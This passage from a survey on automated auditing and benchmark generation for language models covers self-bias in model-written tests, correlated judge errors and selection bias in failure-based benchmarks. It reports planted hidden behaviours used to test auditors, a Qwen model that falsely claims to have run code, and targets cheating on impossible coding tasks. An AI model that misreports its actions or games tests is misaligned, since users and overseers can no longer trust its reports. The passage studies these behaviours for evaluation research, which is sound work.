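The method separated all five planted models from their clean partners, and the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen. It also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. One Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any, although Kane and colleagues' ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0 for two that an earlier large search had failed to find in the model, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. The method also distinguished a Gemma model that expresses distress in long conversations from two models that don't.

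These results show that a method that succeeds on planted behaviours can also succeed on natural ones, but they cover only two natural behaviours, both of which other researchers had already discovered. The method also needs examples of the behaviour it is testing for, so it can only check for behaviours that someone already suspects. The evidence is weaker still for open-ended searches. Anthropic's exploring agent found behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, but there is no way to know how many it missed.

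A failed test is more informative than a successful one. A finder that misses a large, frequent planted flaw will probably miss natural flaws of the same kind, but one that catches it may still miss flaws that are smaller, rarer or of a kind nobody thought to plant. Researchers could learn more from a success by planting the same flaw at several strengths and recording the weakest version the finder detects.

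Planting weaknesses could be fairly simple when testing finders that look for mistakes instead of misconduct. The experiments described earlier on AutoDetect, ProbeLLM and ProbeAgent planted no weaknesses, so they can't show what those systems miss. Liu and Yang added flaws through a layer of software without changing the models, and a researcher could do the same to an agent. The software could end some runs just before the agent saves its report, in 5% of file tasks for one test and in 20% or 80% for others. This would leave the agent's other abilities intact. The researcher could also run the finder on the unaltered agent to see how often it reports unsaved files without the planted flaw.

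## How the finder's own habits shape what it reports

Planted weaknesses test whether a finder can detect flaws that researchers chose. On an ordinary model, the finder itself decides where to look and what counts as a failure, so a different finder may produce a different list for the same target. The models inside a finder can influence its report in three ways:

- **What the generator thinks of asking.** A generator that rarely invents tasks with files is unlikely to discover the unsaved report.
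- **What the generator can answer.** Its mistakes go into the answer key, and a target built on the same model may pass by repeating them.
- **What the judge prefers.** A judge may give higher marks to writing that resembles its own.

Each of these can produce *self-bias*, the tendency of tests to favour the model that writes or judges them. Self-bias may partly explain why GPT-4o had the lowest failure rate in FACT-AUDIT, where it also wrote and marked the tests.

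### When a model writes and marks its own test

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for each language direction. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. Since some judges are more generous than others, the researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best. They then calculated

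self-bias of a model = its rank under its own benchmark − its mean rank under the other models' benchmarks.

A negative number means the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The table averages results for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
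| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Each of the three models came first on the benchmark it made, so a customer choosing a translator could have picked any of them, depending on which model made the test. Claude came last on the two benchmarks made by the other models.

The researchers ran two more versions to separate test writing from judging. In one, the models wrote the texts, but MetricX, a program unrelated to any of the models, scored the translations. In the other, the models judged translations of human-written texts.

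| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judges the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound. Claude's figures fit this, since its bias was much larger when it did both jobs. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only judged than when they did both. The comparison is rough because the human-written texts differ from the generated ones, but judging produced more bias than writing for all three models. Replacing the judge therefore looks like the more useful first step.

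The bias from test writing seems to come partly from a lack of variety in each model's texts. In Bemba and Aymara, each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts and 6% of GPT-4.1's broke down into repeated phrases. The researchers suggest that a model is better at handling the quirks of its own texts, but their direct evidence for this is slight. When translating Gemini's broken Aymara texts, Gemini carried over the repetition in 90.4% of cases and the other two models each did so in 94.2%, a difference of about two texts.

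A filtering experiment gives better evidence. It compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts with the 50 least varied. With MetricX as the judge, the more varied texts reduced self-bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to slightly above zero for Claude. More varied texts didn't remove the bias when the models also did the judging. Claude's fell only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's didn't change significantly.

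It is unclear how far these results apply to weakness-finding, which is usually done in English. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, self-bias stayed within ±0.15. On English chatbot prompts, it was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.205 for GPT-4.1, about the same as on Bemba prompts. The three models ranked weaker open models consistently, apart from GPT-4.1's preference for one Qwen model. Self-bias is therefore most likely to mislead when the models are close in quality.

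The formula is also limited because it compares a model's rank on its own benchmark with its average rank on its rivals' benchmarks, not with its true rank. Suppose three models are equally good and only Claude's benchmark is unfair, ranking Claude first and the others 2.5 on average. Gemini's own benchmark gives it an average rank of 2, but the other two benchmarks give it a mean rank of 2.25, so Gemini appears to have a self-bias of −0.25 even though its benchmark is fair. Some of the self-bias in the table may therefore come from other models' unfair benchmarks.

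### When the generator's mistakes become the answer key

Most finders ask questions with a definite answer, where a model can inflate its own score by making the same mistake when it writes the answer and when it takes the test. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write benchmarks for mathematics and language understanding. They measured self-bias by dividing each model's score on its own benchmark by the average score of a group of models, then subtracting the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. A model that scores 10% above average on the human benchmark and 20% above average on its own has a self-bias of 0.10. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

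They then changed one part of the benchmark at a time. To measure the effect of wording, a model rephrased human-written questions. To measure the effect of question choice, the model wrote the questions, and OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for a person, rephrased and answered them. To measure the effect of wrong answers, the model wrote the answer key for human-written questions.

| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
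|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Wording | 15% | 9% |

The three effects add up to more than the total bias, so they overlap, and the percentages show only their relative size. Wrong answers were still by far the largest source of bias in both subjects. In a finder, a wrong answer key can therefore make a target that shares the generator's mistake look better than one that answers correctly.

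A generator can avoid some of these mistakes by writing only questions it can already answer, but this limits what it can find. For example, *AutoBencher* (2024) searches for topics on which models do badly, and normally gives its generator, GPT-4 Turbo, Wikipedia articles to write from. The best model tested got about 32% of the resulting economics questions wrong. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions from memory, the median model got only 5% wrong.

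Xu and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. A model that had to write a reference translation along with each text produced texts it could translate more easily. On Bemba, Gemini's MetricX score (lower is better) improved from 8.49 to 2.73. Requiring an answer key can thus steer a generator away from subjects that are hard for it, and probably for other models from the same family.

### Changing the finder and keeping the target

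The most direct way to see a finder's influence is to run two finders on one model, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4o. In their main Automated Capability Discovery experiment, GPT-4o was its own scientist, and the system kept 1,330 task families in 25 clusters. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist, the system kept 2,873 task families in 46 clusters.

Sonnet covered many of the same subjects as GPT-4o but added stranger ones, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. One of its tasks asked for a cipher that replaced letters with colour words, and GPT-4o used animal names instead. Sonnet's larger count includes successes, and Sonnet may have been less strict about which tasks were new enough to keep, so the count doesn't show that Sonnet found twice as many weaknesses.

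Changing the target had a smaller effect on the archive. When GPT-4o was the scientist and Llama 3 8B was the target, the 1,395 families the system kept fell into broadly the same categories as before. Repeated runs with GPT-4o in both roles also gave similar collections, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a stable "capability signature" of the target. The similarity could equally come from the scientist, so similar results from repeated runs of the same finder are weak evidence that the results describe the target.

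The results of searches for misconduct also depend on the finder. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test whether Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash would cheat on impossible coding tasks. Three models from other companies scored the transcripts from 1 to 10. With Grok 4.5 as the auditor, the two targets averaged 3.9 and 4.8. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, both scored close to 1. Anyone who had used only GPT-5.6 Sol might have concluded that neither model had a problem.

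The researchers then gave the auditors records of how the targets had behaved on a benchmark of impossible coding tasks. Scores rose for every pair of auditor and target, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditors received only the benchmark's abstract, which suggests that they had mainly lacked an idea for how to set up the test. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the behaviour differently, and each combination had only about 20 runs, so the method may not work in general. When the researchers gave the auditors a real codebase, the Grok auditor's scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8.

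A finder's safety training can also leave gaps in what it tests. When Slater and colleagues tested whether targets would follow harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards refused many of GPT-5.6 Sol's audits as possible cybersecurity risks, so the researchers had to leave that auditor out of the comparison. Counting a refused audit as a clean result would mean reporting an untested model as safe.

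### Two generators, two rankings

Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM with two alternative generators on four targets. The table shows the average failure rate on tests that started from four benchmarks. The main experiment provides figures for a third generator, GPT-5.2, on two of the targets.

| Target | Tests by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Tests by Llama 3.3 70B | Tests by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% | 44% |
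| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% | 42% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% | – |

Gemini did best on Claude's tests, but its one-point lead over GPT-5.2 could easily be chance. On Llama's tests, it did ten points worse than GPT-5.2 and no better than DeepSeek. With 400 tests per target, the ten-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, although many of those tests were variations on one another.

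Where a model appeared weakest also depended on which generator wrote the tests. On Claude's tests, GPT-5.2 failed most often when the tests started from Python problems, at 43%. Its highest failure rate on Llama's tests was 59%, for those that started from popular misconceptions, compared with 28% for the same category in Claude's tests. A developer would therefore start repairs in a different place depending on which report they received.

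Huang and colleagues write that the relative trends across targets stay consistent and that ProbeLLM is robust to the choice of generator. This is true to the extent that both generators find many failures and Ministral is the weakest of the four targets with either one. But the order of the other three targets changes with the generator, and so does GPT-5.2's worst subject. Huang and colleagues also suggest that stronger generators expose more severe failures, but Llama 3.3 70B, generally the weaker of the two generators, produced the higher failure rates.

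Llama may have written more incorrect answer keys, though nobody seems to have tested this. Wrong keys probably don't explain the whole difference. If Claude's keys were all correct, Llama's tests were otherwise as hard as Claude's, and targets failed 95% of tests with a wrong key, then wrong keys would have to make up 39% of Llama's tests of Gemini but only 16% of its tests of Ministral to account for the results. The error rate might differ that much between searches, or Llama may have found subjects that were especially hard for Gemini. Auditing a sample of the recorded failures from each search would help distinguish these explanations.

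*AutoBencher* had a more reassuring result. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the generator, the best model's error rate in economics rose from 32% to 59%, but the order of the Claude and GPT families stayed the same. Claude 3 Opus had also scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Taking the answers from Wikipedia may have limited self-bias, since Yuan and colleagues found that most of it comes from wrong answer keys.

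### Blind spots that models share

A second generator or judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, especially if they come from the same company or share an architecture. More accurate models also tended to make errors that were more alike, so it may become harder to find a checker that makes different mistakes as models improve.

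Some of the overlap in models' errors has little to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one small Llama model. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test would expose this preference.

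Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that to 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15% of false claims, both accept 6.8%. In this example, improving the checkers' accuracy reduces shared errors more than making their errors less correlated.

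Across 15 open models, choosing a partner from another family lowered the average correlation between the two models from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted. That share fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The models were judging fixed true-or-false claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's work. A reviewer from a second company is still worth having, but its approval doesn't show that an answer key is correct.

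Adding more judges helps less when they make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, when the expected number would have been less than one if their errors were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even stronger correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three. Two forecasters who gave every event a chance of about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, however they had reached their forecasts.

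Models may also share ideas about what to ask. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts. On average, the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight different models. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity. They also found that prompting the models differently reliably made their responses more varied. A finder might therefore gain as much from varied instructions as from a second generator.

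Generators seem to share a tendency to write specific questions. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that model-written questions were generally more specific and technical than real users' questions, which were often vague. If a target handles vague requests badly, several generators could all miss that weakness.

### Using several model families

Yuan and colleagues tested a remedy for self-bias that combines several generators. Each generator sees the topics that the others proposed. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question, and the generator that wrote the question reviews its answer after reading the others' answers and reasoning. The system then pools the questions, taking more from the generators whose results agree best with those of the whole pool. Across three subjects and two ways of writing benchmarks, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and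 the average correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the improvement came from pooling questions from different models. In mathematics, the combination of sharing topics, rewording questions and reviewing answers reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Simple pooling then reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting each model's share reduced it to 0.014. Much of this drop is dilution, because if seven models contribute equally, each writes only a seventh of the questions, and a bias of 0.100 shrinks to about 0.014 even if nothing else changes.

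Dilution makes a comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't correct the answer keys. o3-mini judged 87.7% of the answers correct before any of the steps and 89.2% after all of them. With that many wrong keys, many of a strong target's recorded failures would still be false. Pooling also hides which generator exposed a weakness, so a finder should keep each generator's separate results as well as the combined ones.

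A simpler precaution is to remove any judge from the target's own family. *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, used GPT-5.6 Sol as one of two judges. In one of its two settings, after accounting for human ratings, this judge favoured other GPT models about as much as it favoured itself. Using a different GPT model as the judge would therefore not have removed the bias. However, the bias was too small to affect the ranking, which stayed the same when GPT judges' scores for GPT models were left out.

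### Crossing every finder with every target

In a crossed design, several models write tests and every target takes all of them, so researchers can tell whether a set of tests is hard in general or only for a particular target. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) takes this design furthest by having each model write questions, answer them and judge the answers. It also varies the order of the answers and whether the judge knows which model wrote them.

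ProbeLLM's results can illustrate this, although it ran a separate search for each target. Averaged over the four targets, the failure rate was about 15 points higher on Llama's tests than on Claude's. DeepSeek's rate was 15 points higher, as expected if Llama's tests were simply harder or had more wrong answer keys. Gemini's was 25 points higher. The extra ten points are worth investigating because they may reflect either a weakness that Claude's tests missed or a quirk of Llama's questions that affects Gemini.

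A second generator could help check a particular weakness by creating new sibling tasks from its written description, without seeing the original tests. If the target saves its report on the second generator's tasks but not on the first's, the description probably leaves out something about how the first generator writes. A third model should judge both sets.

A crossed design also needs fixed versions of every model in the finder. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) warns that a change in observed failures may come from an updated detector or attack generator instead of an improvement in the target. Rerunning the old finder on the new target, and the new finder on the old target, would separate these two causes.

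### Asking people to write the tests

Human-written tests can show whether a weakness depends on a model having written the questions. *AutoBencher* gave crowd workers the topics its system had found, along with access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write their own questions. The table shows the best model's error rate on each set of questions.

| Subject | Existing benchmark | AutoBencher's questions | People's questions on the same topics |
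|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5.6% | 32.1% | 13.0% |
| History | 10.3% | 44.0% | 26.9% |
| Science | 40.0% | 47.5% | 26.8% |

*AutoBencher* concludes that its findings are robust to who writes the questions. When people wrote them, the economics and history topics were still harder than the existing benchmark, but by much less than with model-written questions. In science, people's questions were easier than the existing benchmark.

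The results for single models are more mixed. Gemini Pro ranked sixth or seventh of 17 models on the existing benchmarks in all three subjects. On AutoBencher's questions, it fell to 15th in economics, 16th in history and 14th in science. On questions written by crowd workers, it was again 15th in economics, but 8th in history and 5th in science. Only the economics weakness clearly appeared on both sets of questions. The other two may have depended on how GPT-4 Turbo wrote AutoBencher's questions, or the crowd workers may have asked about better-known facts.

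Model-written tests can also be easier than human-written ones. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compared human-written and model-written versions of two reading benchmarks. With one exception, models did better on the model-written versions, and on one of the benchmarks the ranking of the models changed. People supplied the answers to the generated questions, so wrong answer keys are an unlikely cause. The result probably differs from *AutoBencher*'s because AutoBencher searches for hard topics, while these generators only had to follow instructions for writing questions.

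Human-written tests are expensive, so it makes sense to save them for weaknesses a developer intends to act on. Twenty or thirty tasks from people who haven't seen the finder's tests would be enough to reveal a drop in failure rate from 60% to 10%, but not to measure a small difference.

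## What happens when found failures become a benchmark

A finder produces a collection of questions that one model, the target, got wrong. Hard questions are scarce because new models soon answer most of an old benchmark correctly, so a researcher may want to publish the collection as a new benchmark and rank many models on it. But even if the questions diagnose the target's weaknesses well, the ranking can be unfair to the target, because the finder searched for its mistakes and not its competitors'.

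Suppose models A and B answer the same 1,000 questions and each misses 200, with 100 of the misses in common. Both have 80% accuracy. If a researcher keeps only the 200 questions that A missed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the researcher keeps B's misses instead, the scores are reversed.

A model's score on this benchmark depends only on how many mistakes it shares with A. The table adds two models that also miss 200 of the 1,000 questions.

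| Model | Score on all 1,000 | Misses shared with A | Score on A's 200 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| A close relative of A | 80% | 180 | 10% |
| B | 80% | 100 | 50% |
| A model with unrelated errors | 80% | 40 | 80% |

Asking A the same questions again corrects only for the mistakes it made by chance. If A got 50 of the 200 right on a second attempt, it would score 25%, still half of B's score. Combining both models' failures makes the test fair between A and B, but puts both at a disadvantage against other models. On the 300 questions that at least one of them missed, A and B each score 33%, while an equally good model with unrelated errors scores 80%.

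### Test sets built against a model

Researchers ran into this problem before language models could search for weaknesses on their own. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets and removed the questions that were easy for one model, the "adversary". The filter, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the questions and drops a question if enough of the classifiers predict the right answer. They repeated this with 18 adversaries, including versions of BERT and RoBERTa.

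Filtering made the test sets harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where a model must decide how two sentences are logically related, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. But the models' ranking depended on which adversary was used. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. The two had been trained separately from that point, so a model can lose places because of mistakes made by another model that shares its pretraining.

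Some of the reordering was probably noise. On the hardest MNLI sets, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few questions could move a model several places. The filter also favoured questions whose answers people disagreed about, especially when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several adversaries might spread the penalty more evenly, but point out that it wouldn't solve disputed answers.

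Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studies newer benchmarks whose makers drop questions that too many models on a panel answer correctly. Suppose a panel has four models, including model A, and the makers keep a question only if fewer than two models get it right. A's answer affects whether a question is kept only when exactly one of the other three models is right. The makers then keep the question if A gets it wrong and drop it if A gets it right, so counting A's answer can never raise A's score on the questions that remain.

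On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the penalty persisted when the panel's models answered in a different prompt format. Filling half the panel with one line of models also put that line's other models at a small disadvantage. The effect on a published ranking can still be limited. MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, was partly filtered by a panel in which descendants of Llama 2 held half the votes. Li found that the unexpected changes in order were mostly among those descendants and models scoring near chance. Li did not establish any reversal among the filter models and the systems not derived from them.

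Selection can also favor the models used to do it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, keeps harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing is the right response, so this could raise those families' scores.

Other selections have had little effect on rankings. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strongly a question had to bring out bias to be kept, and the order of the models barely changed. It did not test whether the result depended on which models were used for the selection. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used Qwen3 models to choose small subsets of six benchmarks. The subsets were better at telling models apart, and this gain carried over to Qwen2.5 models and to a mix of models, with rankings that agreed strongly with those from the full benchmarks. The gain may have carried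 over because the questions were chosen for how well they separated models, rather than because one model had failed them.

### What AutoBencher's objectives reward

*AutoBencher* doesn't simply collect one model's failures. It states what a good benchmark should do and searches for topics that score well on three measures:

- difficulty = 1 − the best model's accuracy
- separation = the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy
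- novelty = 1 − the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from existing benchmarks.

The system scores each topic by adding its novelty, its difficulty and ten times its separation. A topic must also be important, which for factual subjects means its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

A flaw in the benchmark can raise its score on each measure. Difficulty rises when an answer key is wrong, because even the best model loses the point. People who checked AutoBencher's questions found that about 5% of the answers were wrong, with more errors in history and science than in economics and mathematics. Difficulty also rises when a question has several good answers and the key contains only one. For example, one question is about the major advantage Fordism brought to industrial production, and the answer in the key is that it reduced the manpower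 needed. A model that answered "cheaper cars" could lose the point.

Separation rises with any gap between models, whatever its cause. If half the models misread an odd phrase that the generator often uses, the topic appears to separate them well. Chance produces gaps too. *AutoBencher* reports that with 50 questions, the number used to compare topics, separation has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The chosen datasets in history, economics and science scored only 0.026 to 0.042. The objective multiplies separation by ten, so that noise becomes 0.22 points, more than the noise from novelty (0.095) or difficulty (0.039). Chance has therefore probably raised the score of the topic with the highest total.

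Novelty is the easiest of the three to obtain by accident, because a faulty test can score as well as one that finds a real surprise. If the answer key were random, the models' ranking would be unrelated to their rankings on earlier benchmarks, and novelty would be close to its value for a completely unpredictable ranking. When crowd workers wrote their own questions on the chosen topics, novelty stayed at 0.39 in science and fell from 0.43 to 0.34 in economics. In history it fell from 0.39 to 0.17, so much of the surprise there seems to have come from AutoBencher's questions rather than the topics.

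After choosing a topic, AutoBencher writes a larger set of new questions on it. This removes the effect of luck in the first 50 questions, but the topic was still chosen partly because it changed the ranking of the 17 models. The three models that guided the search didn't consistently fall in the ranking. Across history, economics and science, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose four places in one subject and stayed level in two, while Mixtral fell seven places in economics and two in history and stayed level in science. Mistral 7B moved by no more than three places. Choosing topics and then writing new questions may do less harm than keeping the questions a model failed.

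### Crossing designers with answerers

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models design benchmarks. Software summarised an existing benchmark into a "domain card" listing its subjects and typical terms. Six designer models each used the card to write about 300 questions, with quotas for subject, format and difficulty. Ten models then answered all the questions. A program marked most responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked the rest. The researchers did this for nine variants of four benchmarks, covering computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

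This is a crossed design, so the results form a table with a row for each answerer and a column for each designer. Automatic checks removed 1,776 of the 16,669 questions as faulty or impossible to mark. In a separate sample of 146 questions, at least one of two human reviewers found a fatal flaw in five.

Zheng and colleagues rate a question by its discrimination, the correlation between getting it right and doing well on the rest of the test. A wrong answer key lowers discrimination because strong models lose the point along with weak ones. The share of unusable questions ranged from 3.5% for those designed by GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for those designed by a Qwen3 model. Models that designed more unusable questions also tended to have lower discrimination on their remaining questions (r ≈ −0.62).

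That correlation is based on six designer models. Without GPT-5 mini, which had the fewest unusable questions and the highest discrimination, it shrinks to about −0.15. The six models are therefore weak evidence that designers with more invalid questions also write worse valid ones, though invalid questions plausibly make a test less informative.

Models that answered well were only somewhat better at designing tests (ρ ≈ 0.37). At most eight models did both, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.45 to 0.85. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that the strongest model writes the best tests.

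High discrimination isn't always desirable in a finder's tasks either. Suppose a strong agent never saves its report, while weaker agents usually do. A task that requires a saved report then has low or even negative discrimination, because the strong agent fails it. Removing every such task would improve the ranking by general ability, but the benchmark would no longer test for the weakness the finder discovered. A person should check these tasks for a wrong answer key before anyone removes them.

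The crossed design helps to interpret self-bias. On English computer science questions, where the panel included more families, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on their own family's questions than on other families' questions, while Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own. Part of each difference came from question difficulty, since the whole panel scored about 1.5 points higher on GPT's questions than on the others' and about 3 points lower on Claude's. After adjusting for this, GPT still has an advantage of about 1 point on its own questions and Claude a disadvantage of about 6. A model can therefore write questions that are unusually hard for itself, and Zheng and colleagues rightly don't treat a family gap as proof of favouritism.

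### BenchMaker's ten criteria

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader set of criteria and a generator, BenchMaker, designed to meet them. The ten criteria fall into four groups.

| Group | What the benchmark should achieve |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Clear questions with correct answers; questions that test the requested ability |
| Diversity | Varied vocabulary; varied meaning; varied knowledge and skills |
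| Difficulty | Accurate difficulty labels; a hardest subset that challenges advanced models |
| Whole benchmark | Results like those of a human-made benchmark; similar results from reworded requests; low cost and time |

These criteria reveal faults that a single score would hide, but some of them conflict. When the researchers added two methods for correcting the answers to mathematics questions, models' average error rate on the hardest fifth fell from 62.8% to 51.5%. They suggest that wrong answer keys had made the questions look harder than they were. The correction methods may also have replaced some difficult questions with easier ones.

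Some answer keys were still wrong after all the improvements. A manual check of 80 questions found six faulty ones (7.5%). A model acting as judge flagged five questions, only three of which were among those six.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues argue that such errors needn't affect the statistical significance of a ranking. Their calculation assumes that both models have the same accuracy on the faulty questions. In that case, if K is the share of faulty questions,

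observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap.

If 7.5% of the questions are faulty and two models score equally on them, a true gap of 4 points shrinks to 3.7. But a model that shares the generator's mistakes gets credit for them. If it matches 40% of the wrong answer keys and its rival matches 10%, it gains 0.075 × 30, or about 2.3 points, on its rival, which could reverse a close comparison.

None of the ten criteria covers whether the questions were selected for being hard for a model in the ranking. BenchMaker labels a question as difficult when the generator's repeated answers disagree with the answer key, and uses difficult questions as examples for writing harder ones. This could put the generator and related models at a disadvantage. A question can also look difficult because its key is wrong.

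### Agreement with an existing ranking

Researchers usually defend a generated benchmark by arguing that it ranks models much as a trusted one does. BenchMaker's scores for 12 models correlated at 0.967 with their MMLU-Pro scores. Cheng and colleagues similarly cite the 0.95 correlation between AutoDetect's results and Chatbot Arena's.

Two benchmarks can easily reach high agreement when the models they test differ widely. AutoDetect's ten models differed so much in failure rate that almost any reasonable test would rank the best above the worst. Even a plain prompt to GPT-4o mini, without BenchMaker's improvements, produced a benchmark that had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU-Pro. Human-made benchmarks often agree too. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between two sets of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

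A correlation of 0.95 also leaves room for many mistakes between similar models. For ten models without ties, the rank correlation that Cheng and colleagues used is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / 990,

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to the sum. If the new test swaps first with second, third with fourth, fifth with sixth and seventh with eighth, the sum is 8 and the correlation is still 0.95. A customer choosing between the top two models would pick the wrong one.

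*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for programs that analyse tables, shows mathematically that as two independent benchmarks grow, their remaining disagreement over how to rank models depends only on the pair that is hardest to tell apart. Suppose two models would answer 70% and 68% of all possible questions correctly. If their errors are independent, a 200-question benchmark ranks them correctly about two-thirds of the time, and two such benchmarks agree on the order only about 56% of the time. If the second model instead answered 40% correctly, both benchmarks would almost always rank them correctly.

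Matching a trusted benchmark's ranking also doesn't show that any particular weakness is real. Suppose a new benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of which test whether a model saves its report, and the checker for all 50 looks in the wrong folder. Every model fails those 50, but the other 950 still produce the usual ranking. The new benchmark's ranking therefore matches the trusted one exactly, even though the benchmark reports a weakness that no model has.

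AutoDetect's comparison is also limited because each model answered a different set of questions, written in response to its own earlier answers. The correlation suggests that the searches were roughly comparable overall, but it can't show that a fixed benchmark built from one model's failures would be valid.

*AutoBencher* counts a low correlation with existing benchmarks as a success, while BenchMaker counts a high one as a success. Both can be reasonable goals, but neither result shows that the questions are sound, because a highly correlated test may repeat what earlier benchmarks measured and a weakly correlated one may be mostly noise.

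### Building a fairer benchmark

A fairer benchmark uses the search to decide what to test, then discards the questions that exposed the weakness. New questions written from the description of the weakness should stay in the benchmark whether or not the target passes them. If A's 200 misses had nothing in common, A and B should score about the same on new questions of the same general kind. If many of the misses involved dates and A still does worse than B on new questions about dates, B really is better at dates.

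*EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) includes a version of this check in its test of benchmark-building agents. An agent has 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, using results from some models while others are held out. After the agent submits its questions, software collects new responses from every model and measures how often the substitute ranks pairs of models in the same order as the original. Pairs with at least one held-out model are also reported separately. *EvalBuilder* also compares the scores themselves, because a substitute can preserve the order of the models while lowering all their scores.

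Collecting new responses doesn't undo the selection of questions, so the choice of models also matters. If models must help select questions, they should come from several families, and ideally the ranking should cover only models that took no part. A larger panel usually reduces the influence of each vote, unless most of its models are related. *JMedEthicBench* describes a useful check, which compares models that helped filter the questions with related models that didn't, and with models from families outside the filter.

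The benchmark's makers also need to state which tasks the ranking is meant to describe. A test made only of date questions can fairly rank models on dates, but a customer whose work rarely involves dates may need a different model. If a benchmark leaves out a share W of the intended questions, Li gives the difference between two models over all of them as

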